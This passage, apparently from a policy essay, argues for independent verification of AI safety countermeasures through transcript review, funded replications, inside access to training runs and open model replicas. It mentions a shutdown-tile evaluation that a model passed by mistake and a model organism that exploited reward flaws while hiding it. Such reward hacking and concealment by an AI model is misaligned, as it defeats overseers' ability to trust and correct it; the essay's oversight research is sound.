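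The evaluators would also have to read what the model wrote. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks, a model should not avoid a tile that may shut it down. The reasoning version of Qwen3 got an excellent safety score because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it. Evaluators could not have detected this mistake from the score alone, and a model that understood the tile might have behaved differently.

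Paying for independent repetitions should be the easier part. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project. This is a useful precedent because a public body runs the fund and the company doesn't choose the results. The same sum would pay for about 900 repetitions at $8,000 each. With even a small part of its money, a fund could repeat the tests of every countermeasure that a developer planned to use.

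Access is the harder problem. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, yet its researchers had to work from outside the company when they repeated the production experiment. An evaluator can't adequately test a countermeasure that acts during training just by questioning the finished model. They would need to start runs inside the company, or at least watch its staff start them and receive the complete logs.

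Developers could also release an open version of an internal experiment. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a replica, with its data, of an Anthropic model that exploited flaws in its reward and hid that it was doing so. Others can use the replica to test methods for detecting hidden goals. An open version of the production experiment would let small teams test countermeasures on something closer to the real case. They would still have to trust the company's claim that the replica behaves like the original, unless an evaluator with inside access had compared the two.

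Conferences could enforce the first two requirements by rejecting papers that don't meet them, but they have no such power over a company that adopts a countermeasure without publishing. A regulator or a large customer would have to ask that company for the evidence, or the company would have to commit publicly to providing it and let an outsider confirm that it did.
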